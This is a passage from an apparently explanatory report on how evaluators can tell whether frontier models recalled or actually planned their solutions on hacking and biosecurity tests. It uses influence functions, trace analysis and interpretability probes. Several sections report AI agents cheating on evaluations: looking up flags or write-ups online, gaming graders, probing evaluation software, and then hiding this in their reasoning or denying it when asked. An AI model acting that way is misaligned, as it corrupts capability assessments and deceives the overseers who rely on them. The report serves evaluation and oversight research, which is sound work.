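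The most practical version may be to randomize test tasks instead of models. Before training, a developer could randomly choose 200 of 400 hacking tasks and keep their solutions out of the training data. If the finished model solves 70% of the included tasks and 58% of the withheld ones, the gap is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 21. Random assignment makes the two groups equally hard on average, which is difficult to achieve with altered tasks. The method requires no extra training run, but it measures recall only across the whole set, not for any one task. The developer also has to remove every write-up and paraphrase of the withheld solutions, because any remaining copies will shrink the gap.

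## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Retraining shows what a document contributed to a model, but a frontier developer can rarely afford it. Influence functions estimate this effect from the existing model. Specifically, they estimate how much more or less likely a particular answer would be if training had given one document slightly more weight. A developer can calculate this for millions of documents and rank them. If a write-up of a hacking exercise ranks first for the model's solution to that exercise, the model may well have recalled the solution.

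### The formula

In an idealized training run, the weights settle where the total loss is as low as it can get. Each document still pulls the weights in some direction, but the pulls cancel out. Giving one document more weight upsets the balance, so the weights shift a little until the pulls cancel again. An influence function estimates that shift and its effect on the answer:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

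Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, z is the document, L is the model's loss on it, and f is the log-probability of the answer.

- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the document. It gives the change in the document's loss for a small increase in each weight. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- **H** is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. It describes how sharply the total training loss rises when the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's pull into a movement, which is large where few other documents resist it and small where many do.
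- **∇f(θ)** is the gradient of the query, meaning the prompt together with the answer. It gives the change in the answer's log-probability for a small increase in each weight.

If H is computed from the loss summed over all documents, the result estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z. An influence of 1 means the log-probability rises by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

### A model with two weights

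Suppose a model has only two weights. Nearly every training document affects the first, so its curvature is 100. Few documents affect the second, so its curvature is 10. The query is the six-town puzzle with the answer A–B–C–F, and its gradient is (1, 1). A travel guide in the training data has the gradient (−3, 0), and the puzzle book has (0, −1). Then

influence of the travel guide = (1 × 3) / 100 = 0.03

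influence of the puzzle book = (1 × 1) / 10 = 0.10

If the scores ignored curvature, they would be 3 and 1, and the travel guide would rank first. Its gradient is larger, but it acts on a weight that thousands of other documents keep close to its current value.

Retraining gives nearly the same result for the puzzle book. If the book contributes 1 of the 10 units of curvature and every loss is a parabola, retraining with a second copy raises the log-probability by 1/11, or about 0.09, and retraining without the only copy lowers it by 1/9, or about 0.11.

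The estimate is badly wrong for groups of documents. If nine copies of the book supplied nine of the ten units, the separate estimates for removing them would add up to a drop of 0.9 in log-probability. Removing all nine would lower it by 9, making the answer about 8,000 times less likely, because almost nothing else keeps that weight at its current value. As with retraining, a solution that appears in many documents can look unimportant in each of them.

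### Making it work for billions of weights

The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Training of real networks also stops before they reach a minimum, so the matrix may have no usable inverse. Researchers replace it with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping, which guarantees an inverse.

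The most widely used approximation is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The small matrices define a set of directions in which the weights can move, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from data.

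Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied this way had 300 million. They found that larger models drew on text that was more abstractly related to the query. For a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, a top-ranked passage for an 810-million-parameter model was a legal text about the clips that secure an elevator car, while one for the largest model was a worked example about the average number of friends in a group.

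To check that the method could detect recall, Grosse and colleagues also tried famous quotations. The 100 most influential passages all contained near-identical text. The top score was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the first line of *Anna Karenina*, probably because the novel's opening is in so many documents that one more copy makes little difference. Small scores therefore don't rule out recall, and an evaluator has to read the documents at the top of the ranking. Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, suggests that near-identical passages point to splicing, while thematically related ones point to higher-level concepts.

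### Facts and arithmetic

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they reason. The study covered two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pre-training data for one query would take about as much computing as pre-training did, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents, totaling 2.5 billion tokens.

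Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and calculated the slope of the line between two points. The larger model did the same slope questions and solved linear equations. Both models wrote out their steps. The researchers chose problem types that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

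They first checked whether the same documents mattered for different questions. The scores of the 5 million documents usually correlated between two reasoning questions of the same type, so a document that helped the model calculate one slope also tended to help it calculate another. For most pairs of factual questions, they found no correlation. Some of the correlation between reasoning questions came from the way the models formatted their steps. But similar-looking control questions that needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation, so superficial resemblance can't explain the whole effect.

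The models also relied less on any single document when they reasoned than when they recalled facts. A long answer has more log-probability to gain than a short one, so the researchers divided each document's influence score by the answer's information content, −ln P(answer), measured in nats. An answer with a probability of 1% contains 4.6 nats, so a document with an influence of 0.46 scores 0.1 per nat. Documents usually had less influence per nat on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question.

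Finally, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers among the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for calculating slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

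The methods included formulas and short programs, one in JavaScript. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected from their share of the data.

Answers can only rank highly if they are in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500, but they found a complete answer for only one. The low figures for reasoning therefore suggest that the models didn't piece together remembered steps, but they are weaker evidence that the models would not have used a complete solution.

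A sample can also miss the documents that matter most. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents that weren't among the 5 million. They think this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and because it would be odd to need rare documents for simple subtraction. Their reasoning is convincing for arithmetic but would be much less convincing for a hacking exercise, where a single obscure write-up may be the only source.

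### A method learned from many documents

These results suggest a third possibility between recitation and search, in which the model learns a procedure from many documents and applies it to new input.

One can reasonably call this reasoning, since the model has to match the procedure to the problem, apply it to new numbers and carry each result into the next step. People who use a formula from school are reasoning too, although they didn't invent it. Some evidence also suggests that training on procedures can produce general skills. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that small models trained first on suitable procedural data learned multiplication better than models trained first on ordinary web text, though some combinations of data and task brought no benefit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also found gains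 on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

But one can also call it recall of a method. The slope questions specify what to calculate, and the formula supplies every step. A model could know thousands of such methods and still be stuck when none of them fits. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) improved models' reasoning by giving them access to a store of 32 million procedural entries. The entries came from the same fields as the test questions, so the gains may not extend to unfamiliar fields.

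An evaluator needs to know whether the input determines the steps or only the numbers. To find a slope, a model subtracts, subtracts again and divides, whatever the two points are, which is close to filling in a template. Working backward from the goal on a new map is planning, because the roads determine where each step leads. Ruis and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the models didn't look up their answers, but much weaker evidence that they could plan. An evaluator would learn more from the same experiment on path-finding or small simulated networks.

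### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers began to rely on influence functions for language models even while the method had a poor reputation there. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did badly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and that changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

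Newer methods are more accurate but usually need more computation. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four methods in *Bergson*, an open-source toolkit from the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and compared the results with each method's predictions.

| Method | How it works | Rank correlation with retraining |
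|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Traces the effect of each example back through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Does this approximately, using a few saved versions of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's estimates are almost perfect in this test, but the method has to work back through the whole training run. That is realistic for fine-tuning but would take a very large amount of compute for frontier pre-training. The estimates from EK-FAC, which Ruis and colleagues used, only loosely match the true values.

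*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several attribution methods against retraining with one example removed at a time. For GPT-2, AdamW-influence reached a correlation of 0.845, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833, and took less time. Each training run had only 16 steps, though, and documents have much longer to interact in a real run. The software can handle models of up to 110 billion parameters, so speed is becoming less of an obstacle than accuracy.

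Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain part of the error. Methods that follow the training run usually assume a simpler update rule than the one developers use. Their method, AdamW-influence, corrects this and raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.43 to 0.83 in one setting. The remaining error grew with the size of each update and the amount of training after the example. For a billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.67 at a low learning rate and 0.28 at a higher one. The effect of later training is a problem for tracing frontier models, because an enormous number of updates follow a document from early in pre-training.

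A method could match the results of retraining and still mislead a person who reads only the top few documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, and kept the facts that only the first group learned. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they counted how many of the ten sentences a method ranked most influential mentioned both places. With the best method, at most 35% did. On Wikipedia text, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two, and some were fragments such as a city followed by a date.

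Even when a model has learned a fact from particular sentences, those sentences often don't rank at the top, so failing to find a solution among the top documents is weak evidence that the model didn't recall it. The contrast Ruis and colleagues found is more reliable because they used the same method for both kinds of question, but nobody has shown that the method misses facts and worked solutions equally often.

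Influence scores do better at picking out groups of documents that matter. In an experiment described in *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each false fact and retraining reduced the errors more than removing those chosen by simpler methods. *Concept Influence*, from the research organization FAR.AI, measures influence on a trait instead of on a single answer. Training on the most influential part of a set of insecure code raised a model's score for "evil" behavior from about 1% to about 10%. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

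### What the rankings leave out

The formula describes a small change around the finished model, so it can't show whether a document helped the model develop a general mechanism early in training that later documents built on. Grosse and colleagues expected it to miss such effects. Their study and the one by Ruis and colleagues also measured only part of each network, leaving out the attention layers. These layers move information between positions in the text, and a model probably needs them to follow a chain of dependencies.

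Sampling is a more serious problem when only a few documents contain the solution. If a developer trained on 5 trillion tokens and ranked a random sample of 2.5 billion, a write-up of the solution would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the sample. The developer can largely avoid this by first searching the whole dataset for anything related to the task, then ranking those documents together with a random sample. The ranking will still lack documents that the search misses.

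Both studies also looked only at pre-training. Current models learn much of their behavior as agents during post-training, where a model might have practiced on a near-copy of the test. The source of its solution would then be one of its own earlier attempts rather than a document. Quirke and colleagues' toolkit can trace behavior to fine-tuning examples, and Liu and colleagues' software can collect gradients during reinforcement learning. An evaluator who used these tools on one stage would still have to check the others separately.

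### Using it on a hazardous task

Suppose a model has solved a published hacking exercise, and the developer wants to know whether that success should count toward OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. An evaluator with the weights and training data could start by looking for the training documents that most influenced the decisive step, such as the choice of which machine to attack second. Scoring documents by their influence on the whole trace would mostly find ones that explain ordinary commands.

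A ranking of training documents by influence is hard to interpret alone, so the evaluator should produce several more for comparison. One could be for a fact that the model must have memorized, another for a new exercise that uses the same technique as the published one, and a third for a prompt that looks similar but requires no attack. If the published and new exercises share most of their influential documents, the model probably used a general method on both. If a write-up of the published exercise ranks high only for that exercise, recall is more likely.

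| What the ranking shows | Likely explanation | What it implies for a planning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A few documents containing this solution rank far above the rest | Recall | Don't count the success unless the model also solves a version with changed dependencies |
| Many near-copies of the solution, each with a small score | Recall of widely published text | The same |
| Many documents showing the method on other cases, which also rank high for new tasks | A learned procedure | Count it as evidence of planning if the input determined which steps to take |
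| Nothing clearly related to the task | A poor estimate or a missing source | Draw no conclusion |

The contents of the top documents matter more than how concentrated the influence is. In Ruis and colleagues' larger model, the top documents had a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what you would expect if recall depended on a few documents and reasoning on many. This could be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated question was unrelated to it, or it could be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorize it. Either way, an evaluator who classified successes by concentration alone could easily mistake recall for reasoning and reasoning for recall.

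For a threshold like CB-1, it doesn't matter if a few textbooks dominate the ranking, unless they contain the test's own questions and answers. Diffuse influence doesn't lower the risk either, because a model that learned a hazardous method from hundreds of harmless-looking documents can still teach it to a novice. Such knowledge may also be harder to remove by deleting training data, since no short list of documents accounts for it.

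Before relying on a ranking, the evaluator should test it by removing the top documents, retraining a small model or repeating a fine-tuning stage, and comparing the result with what happens when the same number are removed at random. Quirke and colleagues did this for hazardous knowledge. They took a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strictly filtered data and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of biology texts related to biosecurity. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on a public biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

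This is the closest published example, and it shows that accurate tracing is possible for hazardous subjects, at least in fine-tuning. It identifies which text taught the model the subject, but not whether the model recalled or worked out a particular answer. A literature search in December 2026 found no developer that had published an influence analysis to support a threshold decision, though the search did not cover every system card. Developers might have good reasons to keep the details private, since a ranking of the documents that best teach a dangerous skill would help an attacker. They could still publish the method, the retraining check and the share of successes traced to existing solutions.

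## Examining how a particular success was reached

Influence rankings require a model's weights and training data, which outside evaluators rarely get. But they usually have the trace, which can show whether the agent got its answer by doing the task. Someone with the weights can also study the network's internal activity. This may show whether the model already represented a later step when it chose an earlier one.

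### Where the flag first appeared

Milner and colleagues built a tool called CTF-Abacus that works out from the trace how an agent got the flag in a hacking challenge. They ran it on 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from four public collections. The tool works as follows:

1. Arrange the trace as a series of steps, each made up of an action and the response to it.
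2. Label each step with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, analyzing weaknesses or exploiting one.
3. Find where the flag first appears: in a response from the target, in an outside source, or only in the agent's reasoning.
4. Find the first step, if there is one, where the agent really exploited the target.
5. Compare the two. A flag that the target gave up after an exploit counts as a demonstrated exploit, and one that it gave up without any exploit counts as exposed. If the flag first appeared in the reasoning, a person decides where it came from.

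A program can find the flag in the trace, but deciding what counts as an exploit takes judgment, so two language models from different companies label every trace separately. The 1,056 flags the agents recovered break down as follows under Claude Opus 4.8's labels.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
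| Exposed by the task | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up during the test | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87%, depending on the collection. Counting only these flags lowered each model's score by 17–23% and changed the models' ranking considerably. The correction depended much more on the collection than on the model, so an evaluator can't apply the correction from one test to another.

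There also seems to be no quick substitute for reading the whole trace. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28% of the demonstrated exploits and 29% of the unsupported flags, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be careful analysis in one attempt and a lucky find in another, depending on what the agent had already learned.

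Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with the tool on 93.5% of demonstrated exploits and 86.7% of exposed flags. The one-in-ten sample included only about 15 exposed flags, so the true rate of agreement on those could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. If the 93.5% rate holds for all 770 demonstrated exploits, people would dispute about 50. That level of agreement is good enough for estimating a benchmark's overall score, but an evaluator whose finding depends on two or three successes should have a person read those traces.

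### Unsupported does not mean memorized

The table shows that the models had not memorized most of the flags they produced without a demonstrated exploit, which made up more than a quarter of the total. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, reviewers judged that the agent had derived 115 and recalled only 9. On one challenge, all six models worked out the flag without running the intended attack.

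Most of the other flags were exposed, meaning that the agent could read them without breaking into anything. This is a fault in the challenge and doesn't show whether the model had memorized anything. An evaluator who found many exposed flags should repair the challenges, but if many flags were recalled, the evaluator would need altered or new challenges.

In one case of recall, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to download a file it needed but couldn't reach the site. It then described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the correct flag. Recall is unusually easy to recognize here because the agent never had the material to derive the answer from.

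The nine cases cover only recalled flags, though, and leave out recalled solutions. An agent that remembers a published write-up and carries out every step in it will still produce a demonstrated exploit. All four collections are public, so some of the 770 successes probably relied on memory to some extent. The 72.9% figure is therefore evidence of how often the agents carried out an attack, and evaluators shouldn't read it as the share of attacks the agents planned.

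The order of the steps can help distinguish planning from recall. In the exercise with three machines, an agent that is planning should search before it knows where the password is. Going straight to the right file once could be luck, but several such moves in a row, each with no earlier observation to justify it, are a good reason to test the model on a version with changed dependencies.

### Answers found during the test

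Test-time lookup is rarer than recall in these data, with 8 cases in 1,056. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and found the organizers' public solution instead.

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, searched its past evaluations for the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. CAISI found successful examples of both.

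| Test | What the agent did | Successful cases found | Share of attempts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Found a flag or write-up online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 coding tasks) | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the problem | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
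| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (15 tasks on known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several models | 4.8% |

Only the cases in the first two rows are lookup. Unlike training contamination, lookup can happen even when the test is newer than the model, because the answer only has to be accessible while the agent is working. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it.

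To search so many traces, CAISI gave each one to three reviewer models, along with a list of known ways to cheat and a description of the intended solution. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases the models missed, so the percentages are minimums.

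Reading a few traces isn't enough to rule out lookup. If 0.3% of attempts involve it, an evaluator who reads 50 traces at random has an 86% chance of seeing none. For a threshold finding, it makes more sense to read the traces of all the successes the finding depends on, which may be only a few dozen.

Newer models seem to look for shortcuts more often. AISI found that models in its cyber tests commonly searched the internet for solutions and probed the evaluation software for the answer. CyberScoop reports that all five models in the study, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts, so they don't show that successful cheating has become that much more common since CAISI's review. Failed attempts were already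 frequent then. Every model CAISI checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none had succeeded.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

AISI's experiments are another reason not to rely on a model's own account of where an answer came from. When asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. An evaluator who searched only the written reasoning would have missed those cases, which were visible in the commands and responses in the same trace.

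Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, especially on hard tasks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning may contain enough information for monitoring even if it leaves things out. METR compares it to a scratchpad that the model uses for work it can't easily do otherwise, such as planning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to a common test in which researchers add a hint to the question and call the reasoning unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the model never mentions it. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the rest of the computation correctly. This objection is fair, but written reasoning may still fail to reveal recall, because a remembered solution is the kind of influence that a model might not mention.

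In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured when the written steps contribute to the answer in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also had another model judge from the text alone whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe was accurate almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions that take several steps, the probe and the text became informative at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two was smaller than on MMLU but still substantial.

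Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three smaller open models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If confidence starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.35, 0.40, 0.92 and 0.93 over four sentences, most of the gain comes from the third. Most reasoning traces had a single jump like this, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 usually reached it 13–23% of the way through its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b 43–68% of the way through. The reasoning after that point often read like careful rechecking but rarely changed the answer.

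The researchers then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on difficult math problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. The later text still had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. But the steps before the boundary mattered more, and they often included wrong guesses that the model later revised.

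Boppana and colleagues found that the gap between text and internal activity depended on question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more. Differences in their samples may explain some of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues left out every problem a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and these are probably the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the largest gap.

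An evaluator could apply the same method to the 115 flags that agents seemed to derive. If a model can still give the flag when its reasoning is cut off after the first sentence, it may have recalled the flag without needing the rest of the derivation. If it can't, the written steps probably helped it find the flag.

An early answer does not prove recall, however, because the network may have computed it without outputting any steps. Anthropic researchers saw this when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model called the tool and then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its internal activity indicated that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. Someone reading only the trace could easily assume that the tool call had produced the answer.

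### Two criteria for a plan inside the network

The Opus 4.6 example suggests looking inside the network. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish planning from improvisation, in which a model chooses each token only when it gets there. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, some of which correspond to a recognizable word or idea. It counts a feature as part of a plan if the feature meets two criteria.

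- **Future-token encoding.** The feature is active early and promotes a token that the model will write later. More exactly, the later token is among the few that the feature makes most likely.
- **Precursor influence.** When researchers suppress the feature at that early point, the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the goal changes, and the goal token disappears from the output.

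On the map of six towns, a model that is planning should already represent C when it chooses between B and D, so suppressing that representation then should change the choice. If suppressing it has no effect until the model is about to write C, the model was improvising.

Both criteria are necessary because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the model has nothing to plan.

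Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning on 13 of them and improvisation on 11, and could not classify the other 36. One of the 13 tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the "1" that it would need eight tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model also sometimes planned toward wrong answers, so evidence of planning does not establish competence.

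The method left so many tasks unlabeled partly because it needs unambiguous cases. If the goal token already appears in the prompt, the feature may only reflect the prompt. If suppressing a feature turns the output into nonsense, the researchers can't tell whether they removed a plan or just broke the model.

They also gave Gemma the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Researchers at Anthropic had previously used this line to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" were active in Haiku before it began the second line. Suppressing them changed the last word and the words leading up to it, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit." Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and none of its features met both criteria. It apparently found a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.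 Two models can therefore do the same task equally well even if only one of them plans ahead.

### What researchers have found in larger models

Most later work also uses rhymes or grammar, because the goal is easy to identify. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is," where choosing "an" over "a" requires anticipating "accountant." Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an," and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

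The results were weaker for rhyming couplets, which require a longer plan. The researchers could often make the larger models end on a different rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words in between led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models kept the goal but did not work backward from it, and working backward is the part of planning that matters most to an evaluator.

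In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but had almost no effect on the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead of the rhyme information present at the line break.

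By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's the plan?* that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters. They tested 23 models and could change the rhyme in most of them by altering the activity near the end of the first line. But for each model they used whichever position worked best, often the rhyming word itself. Altering the activity there is much like changing the word the model has to rhyme with, so a new rhyme is weak evidence of a plan. Their better evidence comes from removing the first line and asking the model to finish the second line again. All the models returned to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the second line's wording must have led toward it to some degree. Small models probably plan a little, and the two groups seem to disagree mainly about how much should count as planning.

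In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Opus 4.6, the largest model in this literature. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in ordinary English and another to turn the description back into activity. At the end of the line about the carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted it back and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse."

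This shows that the method can find and alter a goal in a frontier-scale model, but it is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The edited description contains the word "mouse," so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Opus 4.6's unedited second line was also identical to the one Haiku wrote in Anthropic's published study. If Opus 4.6 was trained on that study, it may have been reciting the line. Hanna and Ameisen had models write new first lines for their couplets partly to avoid this problem.

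The couplet shows a more general gap in the two criteria. They separate planning from improvisation, but a model reciting a passage may also represent the next important word early, and suppressing that word may well disrupt the recitation. To separate planning from recall, an evaluator has to apply the criteria to a new task.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, though claims about broad themes were more accurate than claims about specific details. The researchers use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then check these with other methods, as they did in the arithmetic case. An evaluator should likewise check such a description with other methods before quoting it in a threshold decision.

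### What each kind of evidence adds to a finding

For a threshold that recall can meet, such as OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, a demonstrated exploit counts even if the model remembered it. The evaluator should subtract flags that were exposed or looked up, because a real target usually won't have exposed secrets or a published solution. Flags that the model derived in its reasoning deserve some credit as evidence of skill, but they don't show that it can carry out an attack.

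For a threshold that requires planning, a verified trace is much stronger evidence if the task was new. A trace in which each step follows from something the agent has just discovered would be strong evidence on a network like Zero Energy, but on a public challenge the agent might be following a write-up.

Traces are less useful for a threshold like CB-2. When a model designs a weapon on paper, no target responds and no step demonstrates that the plan works. The trace can still show which documents the model consulted and whether it copied the plan from them, but experts have to judge the plan itself.

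An internal sign of planning shows that a later goal influenced an earlier choice, which no trace can show directly. At present, it supports only a narrow claim, because these experiments cover plans that fit into a line of verse or a short program. A cyberattack or a weapons project can involve thousands of tokens, many actions and goals that no single word represents. The absence of such a sign is even weaker evidence, because Nainani and colleagues' method was inconclusive on most of the tasks they examined, and a model can also keep its plan in its written notes.

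Developers could start to close this gap by studying one decisive step instead of a whole attack. For example, they could build two versions of a small computer network that look the same at first but require different routes, and let the agent learn which version it is in. Just before the agent chooses a route, they could replace its internal activity with activity recorded in the other version. If it then takes the other route, including the preparatory steps that only make sense for that route, its choice depended on a goal it held internally. Because the network would be new, the agent could not have remembered the route.

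## Combining the evidence into a threshold finding

None of the methods above proves by itself that a model planned, so an evaluator usually has to combine several results. Which result matters most depends on the threshold.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on 40 multi-step hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, to assess it against two thresholds. One concerns attacks on systems with known flaws, and a model can meet it through recall. The other concerns unfamiliar networks, so it requires planning. Before testing, the developer decided that the model would reach a threshold if it solved half of the tasks relevant to that threshold. The developer used a separate set of tasks to choose its prompts and tools.

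The model solves 30 of the 40 tasks. A search of the training data finds six of the tasks, and the model solves five of those. The evaluators then write an equally hard variant of each task in which the original plan no longer works. The model solves 24 of the variants, including three whose originals it failed.

The evaluators also read the traces. In 22 of the 30 original successes, the agent carried out an attack to get the flag. In the other eight, the task exposed the flag, or the agent looked it up or remembered it. The evaluators fixed these weaknesses in the variants, where the traces show a real attack in all 24 successes.

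| Measure | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks solved | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60–86% |
| Solved, among tasks not found in the training data | 25 of 34 (74%) | 57–85% |
| Original tasks solved by a real attack | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40–69% |
| Variants solved | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45–74% |

For the threshold that recall can meet, the evaluator should start with the 22 real attacks, because a remembered attack, unlike a remembered flag, can work outside the test on any system with the same flaw. Leaving out the six leaked tasks gives 20 of 34, or 59%, so the leak makes little difference. If the tasks were virology questions instead, there would be no attack to verify, and the 25 of 34 figure would matter most.

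The evaluator should compare the number of solved variants, 24, with the pass mark for the threshold that requires planning, because the model could not have solved these variants by repeating a memorized plan.

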